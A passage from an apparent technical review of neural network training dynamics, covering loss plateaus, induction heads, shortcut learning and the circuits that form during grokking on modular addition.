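Repetition shortens the plateau in two ways. If the relevant token appears B times in each sequence, the plateau is B times shorter, because the model starts with B times as much attention on that token. If instead one particular token fills the relevant position in a share p of all training sequences, the plateau shortens by a factor of √(p²d + (1 − p)²), which is 2.5 when d is 64 and p is 0.3. The model quickly learns to handle the repeated token, which teaches it where to attend and so lets it learn the other tokens faster.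 The gain also appears on test sequences without repetition, but only for a time, because learning is slower in the long run.

Zucchet and colleagues then trained ordinary two-layer transformers on a task that calls for an induction head. The network sees a list of paired tokens, then the first token of one pair, and must supply the second. Both attention layers formed in a single jump. Doubling the number of pairs made the wait before the jump almost five times as long. Repetition within sequences made the jump happen up to four times faster, and repetition across sequences up to two times faster. Because the researchers varied the data deliberately, these experiments show that repetition affects the timing. Too much repetition taught the network rules that fail elsewhere, such as choosing the most frequent answer in the sequence. The exponents in the timing formulas also varied with the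 architecture, the task and the optimiser, so the formulas cannot predict when a jump will happen in a large language model.

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found a similar dependence on length in a modified transformer. The time until an induction head emerged grew with the square of the context length. They proved that training stays within 19 dimensions of the space of possible weights, and found in experiments that only three of them account for the head's formation.

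### Recall circuits in the learning of facts

Language models also show a plateau when they learn facts about individual people. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a transformer with 44 million weights on invented biographies. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer, which the model could not deduce from anything else. For each person, they used some sentence patterns only for testing, so the model could not succeed by reciting a training sentence.

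The model first learned how common each attribute value was in the whole population. Its loss then plateaued at the level an ideal predictor would reach using only these frequencies. The length of the plateau was nearly proportional to the number of people. After it, the model began to learn which person had which attributes, and at the same time started to make overconfident predictions about people it had never encountered.

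During the plateau, the model increasingly attended to the person's name when it predicted an attribute. Zucchet and colleagues argue that this attention circuit controls the speed of learning, because without it the correction from a wrong answer spreads over irrelevant words instead of reaching the name. To test this, they saved attention patterns from different checkpoints of one model and imposed them on a second model trained from scratch. The second model had no plateau when it used patterns saved after the first model's plateau. Patterns from the first 500 or 1,000 steps worked worse than those of an untrained network, because the first model had initially learned to attend to the type of attribute and neglect the name.

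This intervention is strong evidence that attention held back the learning of facts in these models. It does not show that every such plateau has this cause, since networks with recurrent layers instead of attention also had three phases. Making some people appear more often shortened the plateau, but the models then learned about the rarer people more slowly.

### Syntactic attention in masked language models

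Masked language models such as BERT learn by filling in hidden words from the words on both sides. In BERT, some attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. To predict a hidden "nests", for example, one head may attend to the verb "builds" and another to the adjective "ugly". Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues call this pattern syntactic attention structure in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023). They measured it by testing how accurately they could identify grammatically linked words from the attention patterns alone.

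The loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. Syntactic attention spiked at the start of this drop. Soon afterwards, the models' scores began to rise sharply on BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. Both changes also appeared under continuous measures.

To test whether the attention structure matters, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss that penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically linked words. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three random seeds were:

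| Syntactic attention during training | Loss on hidden words | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 75% |

Suppressing the structure prevented the jump in grammatical ability, although the model still scored 67%, well above the 50% expected from guessing. The penalty might do some of this damage directly, by making it harder to use information from the linked words. But the missing structure also had lasting effects of its own. When the researchers suppressed syntactic attention for longer and then lifted the penalty, the spike never came, and the loss stayed higher than in normal training.

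The experiment also revealed competition between strategies. Under suppression, the loss had a different sudden drop at around 6,000 steps, which the researchers attribute to an alternative strategy that relies less on grammatical links. Brief suppression let this strategy start developing first and slightly improved the model, though the advantage faded with longer training. Lifting the penalty during the alternative strategy's transition produced the worst models.

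### Stages found by internal measurements

Simpler solutions can also delay the formation of an induction circuit. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) studies transformers trained on sequences in which each token depends only on the one before. The networks first gave every token equal probability, then used the frequency of each token in the sequence, and finally switched quickly to the frequencies of token pairs. The paper finds evidence that the single-token solution delays the more accurate pair-based one.

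Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, looked for stages without choosing a circuit in advance. They estimated the local learning coefficient λ, the measure of a solution's complexity, throughout the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights. Wherever the λ curve briefly levelled off, they marked a boundary between stages. This gave five stages, four of which they matched to changes in the model:

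1. The model predicted each token from the one before it.
2. It learned common longer phrases and began to use the positions of tokens.
3. Previous-token heads formed.
4. Induction heads formed, and in-context learning improved.

Training runs with other random seeds divided into similar stages. A second transformer, trained to infer linear rules from examples in its input, also went through stages. It first learned the best answer it could give without using the examples, then learned to use them, and later specialised in the kind of data it was trained on.

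Hoogland and colleagues matched the stages to these events after training and did not intervene on λ. Their title says that the geometry "drives" development, but the experiments show only that the two change together. They call the evidence preliminary. A boundary in the λ curve need not mark a jump, since they expect changes in larger models to be more gradual.

Researchers can apply the same measure to a single attention head by varying only that head's weights. Wang and colleagues did this in a two-layer transformer, according to Barez and colleagues. The curves for different heads diverged over training, and heads with the same function had similar curves. They also found a previously unknown circuit for common token sequences whose parts may be separated in the text. Researchers can use the method without knowing what kind of head they are looking for, but it takes a lot of computation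 and they have used it only on very small models.

*Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) used artificial grammars to calculate where the plateaus should lie. A starting symbol expands into two or three symbols, each of those expands in turn, and three rounds produce a sentence of 8 to 27 tokens. The network has to predict the last token, but the final tokens may belong to a group of two or a group of three, and different rules apply to each.

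Parley tested the networks on sentences made entirely of groups of three, which account for only about one in 8,000 training sentences. The loss fell in stages, and Parley examined one checkpoint from each:

| Training step | Information the network used |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | The two preceding tokens, without knowing whether the last group has two or three tokens |
| 16,384 | The same two tokens, with the correct group size |
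| 262,144 | Two levels of grammatical rules |
| 2,097,152 | All three levels |

Guessing at random among eight possible tokens gives a loss of 2.08. Parley's formulas, which use the grammar and not the training curves, put the first two plateaus at about 1.21 and 0.69. The measured loss agreed well with these levels.

Linear probes on the network's activity showed matching internal changes. At the second checkpoint, they could identify the hidden symbol behind the second-to-last group of three, and at the last checkpoint, the symbol behind the first nine tokens. Networks trained on mixed sentences built up this information in their first half and used the second half to refine the prediction. When Parley trained a three-layer network only on groups of three, each layer instead added one level of rules. The training data therefore shaped how the network organised its computation. Parley did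 not alter the hidden symbols inside the network, so the evidence linking each symbol to each drop in the loss is only correlational.

### Why these jumps need no memorising stage

Unlike in grokking, performance on the training task itself does not improve during these plateaus. The networks of Singh and colleagues were still guessing between two labels. The biography model had learned nothing specific to any person, and it began storing the facts its task required after the plateau. Parley's networks received new sentences throughout training, from a grammar that can produce about 10¹⁶ sentences from groups of three alone.

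Chen and colleagues describe a "memorization phase" in BERT, during which the complexity of the network's internal activity rises. This phase comes after the spike in syntactic attention and before the improvement in grammar, so it cannot be a precondition for the spike. Training on very repetitive sequences can produce something closer to grokking. In the paired-token task, networks trained this way first learned rules that failed on the test, and their test accuracy began to rise only late in training.

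## How shortcut learning produces abrupt changes

A shortcut can cause a sudden change when a network learns it, when a better rule replaces it later in training, or when the correlation it depends on doesn't hold in new data. In the last case, the network's behaviour changes even though the network itself does not.

### Shortcuts in images and text

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network that learns to sort bird photos into waterbirds and land birds. Most waterbirds in the training photos have water behind them, so the network can get most answers right from the background alone. If it relies on the background, it misclassifies a waterbird standing on land.

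A network trained on text may have to judge whether one sentence follows from another. If the answer in the training data is usually "yes" when the two sentences share words, the network can learn to check for shared words. It will then wrongly accept that "the lawyer smiled" follows from "the judge near the lawyer smiled". Preference data can also contain shortcuts, for instance if raters tend to choose longer answers.

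Researchers disagree about how to define a shortcut. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, list three definitions in use: a feature that works on ordinary test data but fails when the data change, a feature with no causal link to the label, and a feature that small deliberate changes to the input can disrupt. Their own definition compares two features on pairs of examples where the features conflict, and the one that misleads the network more is a shortcut relative to the other. This definition is precise but very broad, because they prove that if a network makes any errors, some feature counts as a shortcut relative to the real one. Saying that a network "uses a shortcut" therefore explains little until someone names the feature and measures how much the network relies on it.

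### Why networks learn shortcuts first

Simplicity bias is the tendency of networks to learn simple rules before complex ones. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for studying training dynamics, summarises some of the evidence. Refinetti and colleagues found that networks first learn the differences between the averages of the classes, then how pairs of features vary together, and only later subtler statistics. Chang and Bergen found that early in training, language models form a subnetwork that predicts each token from the one before it. But the bias may be towards patterns that are very common in the data, which may just happen to be simple.

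Li and colleagues trained a network to tell whether a handwritten digit was below 5, using digits whose colour usually matched the answer. The network learned the colour quickly and the digit's shape later. This fits the linear networks of Saxe and colleagues, which learned the strongest correlations first. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) adds that in a linear network, the shortcut can still influence the output more than other features do after training has converged.

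### A proof that the shortcut wins

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) followed the whole process mathematically in a small nonlinear network. Every example has d inputs, each either 1 or −1. The label is 1 if the first two inputs differ and −1 if they are equal, a rule known as XOR. Neither of these two inputs predicts the label on its own.

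The third input, x₃, is the shortcut. It equals the label in a fraction 1 − λ of examples (the majority) and has the opposite sign in the remaining fraction λ (the minority). This λ is unrelated to the local learning coefficient. The remaining inputs are random noise. If λ is 0.1, a network that outputs x₃ is right on every majority example and wrong on every minority example, so its overall accuracy is 90%. In the terms of Abbe and colleagues, XOR has a leap of 2 and the shortcut has a leap of 1.

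The network has two layers of weights with ReLU units between them, and stochastic gradient descent trains it on a fresh batch of examples at every step, so it cannot succeed by memorising. Each neuron has a weight w₃ on the shortcut and an output weight a, which determines whether the neuron raises or lowers the network's output when it is active. Training goes through three phases:

1. **Sign alignment.** A neuron helps on the majority if w₃ and a have the same sign. If they start with opposite signs, training pushes w₃ through zero until they match.
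2. **Exponential growth of the shortcut.** Each step now increases the size of w₃ by roughly η(|w₃| + θ), where η is the step size and θ the scale of the starting weights. The weights on the XOR signal can grow by a similar factor per step, but the added constant is smaller by a factor of about √d. With 10,000 inputs, the shortcut gets about 100 times the head start. By the end of this phase, the network's answer matches x₃ on nearly all inputs.
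3. **Slow growth with the signal suppressed.** The network is now increasingly confident on the majority, so these examples produce only weak gradients. The minority examples still produce strong ones, but they are too rare to teach the network XOR in the time available.

The second phase works like the early growth in the two-weight network. The first two phases together take about log log d / η steps, while the third takes about (log d / log log d + log(1/θ)) / η, so the share of training in which the network adopts the shortcut approaches zero as d grows.

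In the third phase, w₃ changes per step by about

η × w₃ × (1 − λ − q)

where q is, on average, the probability the network gives to the label that x₃ suggests. It starts near 0.5. With λ = 0.1, growth would stop at q = 0.9, when the network's confidence in the shortcut equals the shortcut's actual reliability.

LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that after about log d / η steps, accuracy tends to 1 on the majority and to 0 on the minority as d grows. Margalit Glasgow had already proved that a network of this kind learns XOR from about the same amount of data if there is no shortcut. The shortcut therefore prevents the network from learning the rule in that time.

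The theorem requires λ to shrink faster than 1/log d, a strong condition that makes minority examples vanishingly rare as the number of inputs grows. This condition keeps the shortcut growing until the end of the period the proof covers. The proof needs it only for the third phase, so the network also adopts the shortcut rapidly when λ is constant. The theorem does not cover what happens if training continues for much longer.

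### When the real feature catches up

If λ stays constant, the network eventually becomes more confident in the shortcut than the data justify, and w₃ starts to shrink. LaBonte and Muthukumar simulated this with 100 inputs and ten neurons. When λ was large enough, several neurons learned the XOR signal around step 500. Those neurons had small weights on the shortcut, while others kept large ones, so the network had split into two subnetworks. In simulations with 50 neurons and a large λ, the network eventually classified both groups perfectly. The researchers call this evidence preliminary.

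They also worked out an idealised case with a single neuron. The shortcut's weight first settles at √g, where g = log((1 − λ)/λ). The signal's weight then grows exponentially from a small value v and overtakes the shortcut after

log(√g / v) / (2λ(1 − λ)g)

units of time, where one unit is 1/η steps. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, calculated a related quantity. Once part of a network has learned the shortcut as well as possible, the gradient that teaches the real feature to the rest of the network falls to a fraction 4λ(1 − λ) of its normal size. With v = 0.001 and a step size of 0.05, the two formulas give:

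| Minority share λ | Gradient left for the real feature | Steps until the signal overtakes the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | about 340 |
| 0.1 | 36% | about 370 |
| 0.01 | 4% | about 1,700 |
| 0.001 | 0.4% | about 11,400 |

Making the minority rarer has little effect at first, but then greatly delays learning of the real feature. Qiu and colleagues saw the same pattern in experiments with more complicated features. As the correlation grew stronger, the time needed to learn the real feature barely changed until the correlation reached a threshold, then rose steeply.

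The calculation also shows why the switch can look abrupt. With λ = 0.01, the signal's weight is only about 2% of the shortcut's halfway through the waiting time. This one-neuron model starts classifying every minority example correctly when the signal overtakes the shortcut, so minority accuracy jumps from 0 to 100% although both weights change smoothly. This is the scoring effect that Schaeffer and colleagues described. In a real network, different examples could switch at different times.

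Learning does not always separate into a shortcut phase and a later phase for the real feature. When Qiu and colleagues used features with a staircase structure, in which learning a simple part helps with the next one, the network learned the shortcut and the real feature at the same time. Methods that look for minority examples among the mistakes of a half-trained network did poorly on this staircase data, though they worked when the shortcut was much simpler than the real feature.

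Training settings also affect which feature dominates. In the coloured-digit experiment, Li and colleagues found that random noise in the images strengthened the bias towards colour, while smaller batches weakened it. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares stochastic gradient descent with Muon, an optimiser that learns different features at more similar speeds. Each image in this comparison contained a handwritten digit and a single pixel that acted as a shortcut. Stochastic gradient descent did better when the pixel was faint, because the digit was then the dominant feature, and Muon did better when the pixel was bright.

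### Persistence, coexistence and replacement

A network that has adopted a shortcut may keep relying on it, learn the real feature alongside it, or replace it with the real feature. Accuracy on minority examples, where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, identifies the first outcome but can't distinguish the other two, because a network can answer these examples correctly while still representing the shortcut internally.

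Qiu and colleagues measured this by retraining only the last layer of a trained network on balanced data, in which the shortcut no longer predicted the label. They did this once to predict the shortcut and once to predict the real feature. The accuracy in each case shows how much information about that feature the earlier layers hold.

| Outcome | Accuracy on minority examples | Shortcut inside the network | Conditions |
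|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Near zero | Dominant | Minority examples vanishingly rare or absent |
| Coexistence | High after enough training | Still present | Strong but imperfect correlation |
| Replacement | High | Fades during training | Weak correlation, with agreement in about 60% of examples |

Qiu and colleagues found that a network can learn the real feature alongside the shortcut. Even when the shortcut agreed with the label in 99% of examples, a network with an unlimited supply of new examples eventually learned the real feature perfectly. When the dataset was limited, however, the slower learning of the real feature led to worse final performance.

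The shortcut survived in these networks partly because the neurons that had learned it mostly continued to represent it. It also remained slightly useful, because a little weight on a correlated feature still lowers the loss as long as the real feature does not make the network's predictions completely certain.

Retraining the last layer also made networks more accurate on minority examples, mainly by reducing the weights on the shortcut's neurons. The improvement was largest early in training, when the network already contained information about the real feature but its output did not use it. Retraining the last layer can therefore serve as a progress measure for the switch.

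### Sudden failure without a change in the network

Suppose a network relies entirely on a shortcut that agrees with the label in 95% of the training data. With the same weights, it scores 95% on a test set with the same correlation, 50% if the shortcut becomes random, and 5% if the correlation reverses. A user who sees accuracy collapse this way after deployment can confirm that the data are responsible, rather than a change in the model, by running the same checkpoint on the old and new data.

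Researchers can also make the reverse mistake of overlooking an abrupt change. If the network switches from the shortcut to the real feature during training, its score on the ordinary test set rises only from 95% to 100%, even though its accuracy on the minority of examples where the two features disagree rises from 0 to 100%. To detect the switch, researchers therefore need to test the network on a fixed set of these minority examples at many checkpoints.

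Networks can also fail on new data for reasons other than shortcuts. In *Feature Contamination*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained networks to reproduce the internal representations of CLIP, a large model trained on images and captions that performs well on changed data. These networks did about as well as CLIP on ordinary test data. On changed versions of ImageNet, a standard collection of photos, they closed only about half of the robustness gap between conventionally trained networks and CLIP. The researchers argue that spurious correlations cannot explain the remaining gap, because CLIP's representations should contain them too.

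They then proved that a two-layer ReLU network can fail on new data even when the background is uncorrelated with the label. Its neurons tend to respond more to one class than to the other, and they also learn whatever background is present when they respond, so changing the background changes the output. This effect, called feature contamination, is unrelated to the presence of test questions in training data.

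### Does weight decay drive the switch?

Khanh and Hoa (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, propose that weight decay makes networks abandon shortcuts, and that the same mechanism explains grokking. The theory concerns the squared norm, the sum of the squares of all the weights. A shortcut supposedly needs a few very large weights, while a rule based on real features spreads its work over many small ones. If both fit the training data, weight decay slowly shrinks the weights until the network leaves the shortcut. The predicted delay is proportional to

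log(norm of the shortcut solution / norm of the real solution) / (step size × decay strength)

so doubling the strength of weight decay should halve the wait. The theory also predicts three regimes. Under weak decay the network should stay with the shortcut, under intermediate decay it should switch after a delay, and under strong decay it should fail to learn.

Khanh and Hoa tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten categories. They put a coloured border around each training image and gave each category its own colour. A convolutional network with about 288,000 weights trained on these images for 200 passes through the data. The researchers then measured its accuracy on clean images, which had no border. With the decay strength fixed at 0.1, the results were:

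| Share of training images with the matching colour | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|
| 50% | 78.2% |
| 80% | 74.8% |
| 95% | 58.5% |
| 100% | 10.2% |

A stronger shortcut made the network worse at recognising the objects. With a perfect shortcut, it did no better than guessing among ten categories. But weight decay was the same in all four rows, so these results do not test whether it causes the switch. Nearly any account of shortcut learning would predict the same trend, because the network learns from images with the wrong border colour that the border is unreliable.

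The more relevant experiment fixed the share of matching colours at 95% and varied the decay:

| Strength of weight decay | Change in the squared norm | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (0.001–0.01) | Grew, with less than 1% decline from its peak | 58–69% |
| Intermediate (0.05–0.3) | Peaked, then fell by up to 21.6% | 55–58% |
| Strong (0.5–1.0) | Fell by 42–64% | 26–44% |

The theory predicts that networks with weak decay should remain stuck on the shortcut, yet they did best on clean images. Khanh and Hoa still count the three regimes as confirmed, and one caption places peak accuracy at intermediate decay, which contradicts the reported numbers. They also report a correlation of −0.43 and concede that the predicted relationship between decay and delay does not hold on these images.

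Weight decay gave more favourable results in larger networks. In ResNet18, a standard image network with about 11 million weights, clean accuracy was 73.9% at a decay strength of 0.01, 78.1% at 0.1 and 74.7% at 1.0. A version without normalisation, a step that rescales the network's internal activity, also did best at 0.1. These are single runs at only three strengths, but they suggest that some weight decay can help.

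In another variant, Khanh and Hoa replaced the usual batch normalisation with group normalisation, which rescales activity within each image instead of across a batch. The squared weight norm fell by 67%, compared with 66% in the standard network, but clean accuracy was only 50.5%. They conclude that shrinking weights are necessary but not sufficient for a successful switch. However, their small networks with weak weight decay reached up to 69% clean accuracy while the norm hardly fell from its peak, which casts doubt on whether shrinking is necessary.

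The theory is also inconsistent about which solution has the larger norm. Its central definition gives the shortcut the larger norm, but the argument for why training reaches the shortcut first gives it the smaller norm, as does a later discussion of language models. If the shortcut had the smaller norm, weight decay would help to keep the network there. The proof of the delay is also incomplete, because it shows how long the weights take to shrink to the size of the real solution, but a network can reach that size without having learned the real solution.

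On two more realistic datasets, stronger weight decay did not improve accuracy on the worst-performing group. For birds on land and water backgrounds, this accuracy stayed between about 7% and 9% at every strength. In a smile-recognition task with blond hair as the suspected shortcut, it fell from 89.1% to 87.0% as decay increased. Khanh and Hoa attribute these results to the absence of a condition they call "clean norm separation". Part of that condition is a sharp switch from the shortcut to the real feature. Nobody can check for this before training, so the condition is easier to use for describing failures than for predicting them.

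*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026), a companion paper on grokking, also provides evidence against the norm as the immediate cause. In an experiment that controlled for the norm, generalisation was more closely tied to a change in the network's internal representations. The evidence as a whole supports weight decay as one influence on shortcut reliance, but not as the general cause of the switch.

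### How more data changes the preferred solution

A larger training set can also move a network from a shortcut to a real feature. Marty and colleagues explain this in terms of compression. Imagine sending someone all the labels in a dataset as briefly as possible. You could first describe a rule that predicts the labels and then send corrections for its errors. The total cost of N labels is

bits to describe the rule + N × bits per label for corrections

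Suppose the real rule takes 2,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut but saves 0.2 bits per label. Describing the solution and the labels together then takes fewer bits with the shortcut below 10,000 examples and with the real rule above that. As in the free energy calculation, the preferred solution switches while the two solutions stay the same.

The researchers tested this on images of handwritten digits with a coloured shortcut. They measured each feature's complexity by how much data a network needed to learn it alone, and used this to predict the dataset size at which networks would switch features when both were present. They then trained separate networks on datasets of different sizes. Across all the variations they tried, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. However, the theory predicts a sudden change, while real networks moved gradually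 from one feature to the other and used both near the switching point.

More data can also make a network less robust. In another version, each image carried a watermark that predicted the label better than the digit did, but using it required learning many separate patterns. Networks trained on a moderate amount of data relied on the digit, while those trained on more data relied on the watermark.

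### From word position to meaning

In *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024) found a sharp switch in a simplified attention layer. The final version appeared in the *Journal of Statistical Mechanics* in July 2025. An attention layer can select which words to combine by their positions or by their content. In English, for instance, the subject usually comes before the verb, so position alone gives some information about how words relate.

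The model uses artificial sentences of two tokens, each a list of d random numbers. A fixed "teacher" calculates the correct output by mixing the tokens, partly according to their positions and partly according to their content. A single attention layer has to learn this mixture from n sentences. The researchers calculated the lowest training loss the layer can reach when n and d grow very large with the ratio n/d fixed.

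They found two competing minima of the loss, one positional and one semantic. In the positional minimum, the learned weights align with the code for position and not at all with the teacher's rule for content. In the semantic minimum, the reverse is true. The positional solution has the lower loss below a critical value of n/d, and the semantic one has the lower loss above it. At that value, the best solution changes abruptly and the error on new sentences drops noticeably. A task that depends more on position needs more data before the switch.

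This is closer to a phase transition as physicists define it than the other changes described here, because the calculation has a well-defined infinite-size limit. Simulations with 1,000 dimensions agreed well with the theory, and agreement in smaller simulations improved as the size increased. Position is a simpler, partial solution that the layer learns when data are scarce, but it is not strictly a shortcut in this model, since the teacher uses it too.

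Below the critical value, the attention layer did worse than a linear layer that can use only position. It overtook the linear layer only after it had enough data to use content, and in some cases overtaking it took more data than the switch did.

The paper compares the best solutions for different amounts of data and does not analyse the course of training, although ScienceBlog's *AI Language Models Learn Like Children, Then Flip a Switch* describes the result as a change that happens as training continues. In most simulations, the researchers started gradient descent close to the solution they wanted to examine. Starting close to the semantic solution required knowing the teacher's weights. From random starting weights, training could end in either solution or get stuck in a different one, so enough data does not guarantee that a network will make the switch.

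## What changes inside a network that groks

In grokking, a general rule replaces memorised answers rather than a shortcut. Barez and colleagues describe grokking as the controlled setting in which researchers have demonstrated progress measures most completely, because they have worked out the circuit that small networks learn.

### The discovery

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small transformers to fill in missing entries in tables of mathematical operations. In their best-known run, the operation was division modulo 97, where results wrap around at 97. The full table has 9,312 entries, and the network trained on a random half. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4, and the network had to learn from the equations alone how the symbols relate.

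The network answered nearly all the training equations correctly within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the held-out half hardly improved until about step 100,000 and did not approach 100% until nearly step 1,000,000. Its loss on the held-out equations rose for most of the first 100,000 steps, which would normally lead people to stop training. In this extreme case, Power and colleagues trained the network without weight decay and for ten times their usual limit to emphasise how late generalisation can begin.

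The delay depended on how much of the table the network saw. When the task was to combine two rearrangements of five objects and the training set held 25–30% of the table, removing one more percentage point made the median time to generalise 40–50% longer, so removing five points would make it five to eight times as long. The time needed to fit the training set stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. With larger training sets, accuracy on training and held-out equations rose almost together. For some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network never generalised within the time allowed, even with 95% of the table.

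Plots of the output weights gave a first hint of what the networks had learned. After training on modular addition, the numbers formed a loop, counting up in steps of 8.

### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the circuit behind this pattern. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It generalised after about 10,000 steps. To add a and b modulo p, the trained network does the following:

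1. It places each number on several circles. On circle k, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/p, which the network represents by its cosine and sine. The number k is the circle's frequency.
2. The attention heads and neurons combine the two numbers' coordinates into those of the summed angle. Writing w for 2πk/p, they use the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
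3. For every possible answer c, the output layer turns back by the angle of c, which gives cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).
4. It adds up these values over all the circles it uses, and the answer with the highest total wins.

A full turn around a circle changes nothing, just as subtracting p changes nothing in modular addition, so the wrap-around needs no separate step.

Take p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4. The sum is 9, which wraps around to 2. With frequencies 1, 2 and 3, the scores are:

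| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

The answers 1, 0 and 6 have the same scores as 3, 4 and 5 respectively. With frequency 1 alone, the correct answer would score 1 and its neighbour 0.62. With all three frequencies, the gap between them is 3.5, because a wrong answer that scores well on one circle scores badly on the others.

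The transformer could have used 56 frequencies but relied on only five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct one. At frequency 35, the same answer scores −0.990, which nearly cancels the 0.998.

### Removing parts of the circuit

Nanda and colleagues tested their account with ablations, which remove part of a network's computation to see what depends on it. Ten directions in the neurons' activity carry the cosines and sines of the five frequencies.

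| Change to the trained network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the output | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' activity | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove only the ten directions | 5.27 |

Guessing evenly among 113 answers gives a loss of 4.73, so without these directions the network did worse than guessing. Removing everything except these directions slightly improved its performance. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output also raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did not raise it.

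The account also fits most of the individual neurons. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. Replacing their activity with the formula's output raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged. Four networks trained with other random seeds learned the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each, but the frequencies differed between networks.

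### Three stages of training

The ablations also provide two progress measures. Restricted loss is the network's loss when its output keeps only the five frequencies, so it shows how well the circuit works by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when the output keeps everything except these frequencies. It shows how well the network can still answer from memory. Nanda and colleagues used them to divide training into three stages:

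| Stage | Steps | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

After the first stage, the network answers the training examples from memory and does not use the five frequencies. During circuit formation, it increasingly relies on the circuit even for examples it has already memorised, although the training loss stays flat. In the cleanup stage, weight decay removes the rest of the memorised solution.

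Circuit formation takes up 8,000 of the 9,400 steps before the test loss drops. The inside of the network therefore changes gradually for most of the plateau, and the test score jumps at the end. Until then, the remains of the memorised solution interfere with the circuit's answers on unseen pairs. Nanda and colleagues found that a half-trained network became more accurate when they removed everything except the five frequencies from its output.

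As with shortcuts, part of the jump in accuracy can come from scoring, because an answer changes from wrong to right only once the growing circuit outweighs the memorised part. But this threshold can't fully explain the sudden change, because the test loss has no threshold and also drops suddenly. During cleanup, the sum of the squared weights falls faster than before, and the weights concentrate sharply on a few frequencies. The slope of the restricted loss also changes when the test loss begins to drop, so the circuit's progress is not perfectly steady.

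Nanda and colleagues computed both measures after training because they needed the finished network to identify its frequencies. They also calculated the excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies at every checkpoint and took the highest, which gave similar curves. This version doesn't require the finished network, but researchers still have to know that the solution will consist of frequencies. All five of their networks finished memorising by about step 1,400, but the later stages came at different times. The researchers say they cannot predict when the jump will happen.

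### Other ways to add on a circle

*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes a second algorithm, which some small transformers learn instead. It names the circuit of Nanda and colleagues the clock and the new one the pizza. A pizza network averages the points for a and b, which gives a point inside the circle, and its neurons then double that point's angle. The clock has to multiply its inputs, whereas the pizza needs only absolute values, which ReLU units compute easily. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives the resulting score for an answer c on one circle:

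|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The first factor is small when a and b lie nearly opposite each other, because their midpoint is then close to the centre. With p = 7 and k = 1, the factor is 0.90 for the pair 5 and 4 but only 0.22 for 5 and 1. On circle 2 (k = 2), it is 0.90 for 5 and 1, so a network with several frequencies can handle both pairs.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the clock and pizza algorithms are both versions of an approximate Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem shows how to recover a number from its remainders after division by several other numbers. In a pizza network with p = 59, a neuron of frequency 15 responds to numbers about 3.9 (59/15) apart, so one that responds strongly to *a* also responds to *a* + 4 and *a* − 4. Each group of neurons with the same frequency therefore leaves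 several candidates, and combining the groups singles out one.

### How neurons settle on a frequency

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a simpler network, with one hidden layer of 512 neurons and no attention. In the main experiments, the network learned addition modulo 23 from the complete table, with no examples held out for testing. Each neuron settled on one frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11 possible frequencies.

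A single neuron doesn't reliably indicate the answer. Its output contains the useful term cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), but also errors that depend on its phase, which is how far its wave is shifted. Neurons with the same frequency have evenly spread phases, so most of their errors cancel when the network adds their outputs. He et al. compare this to a majority vote.

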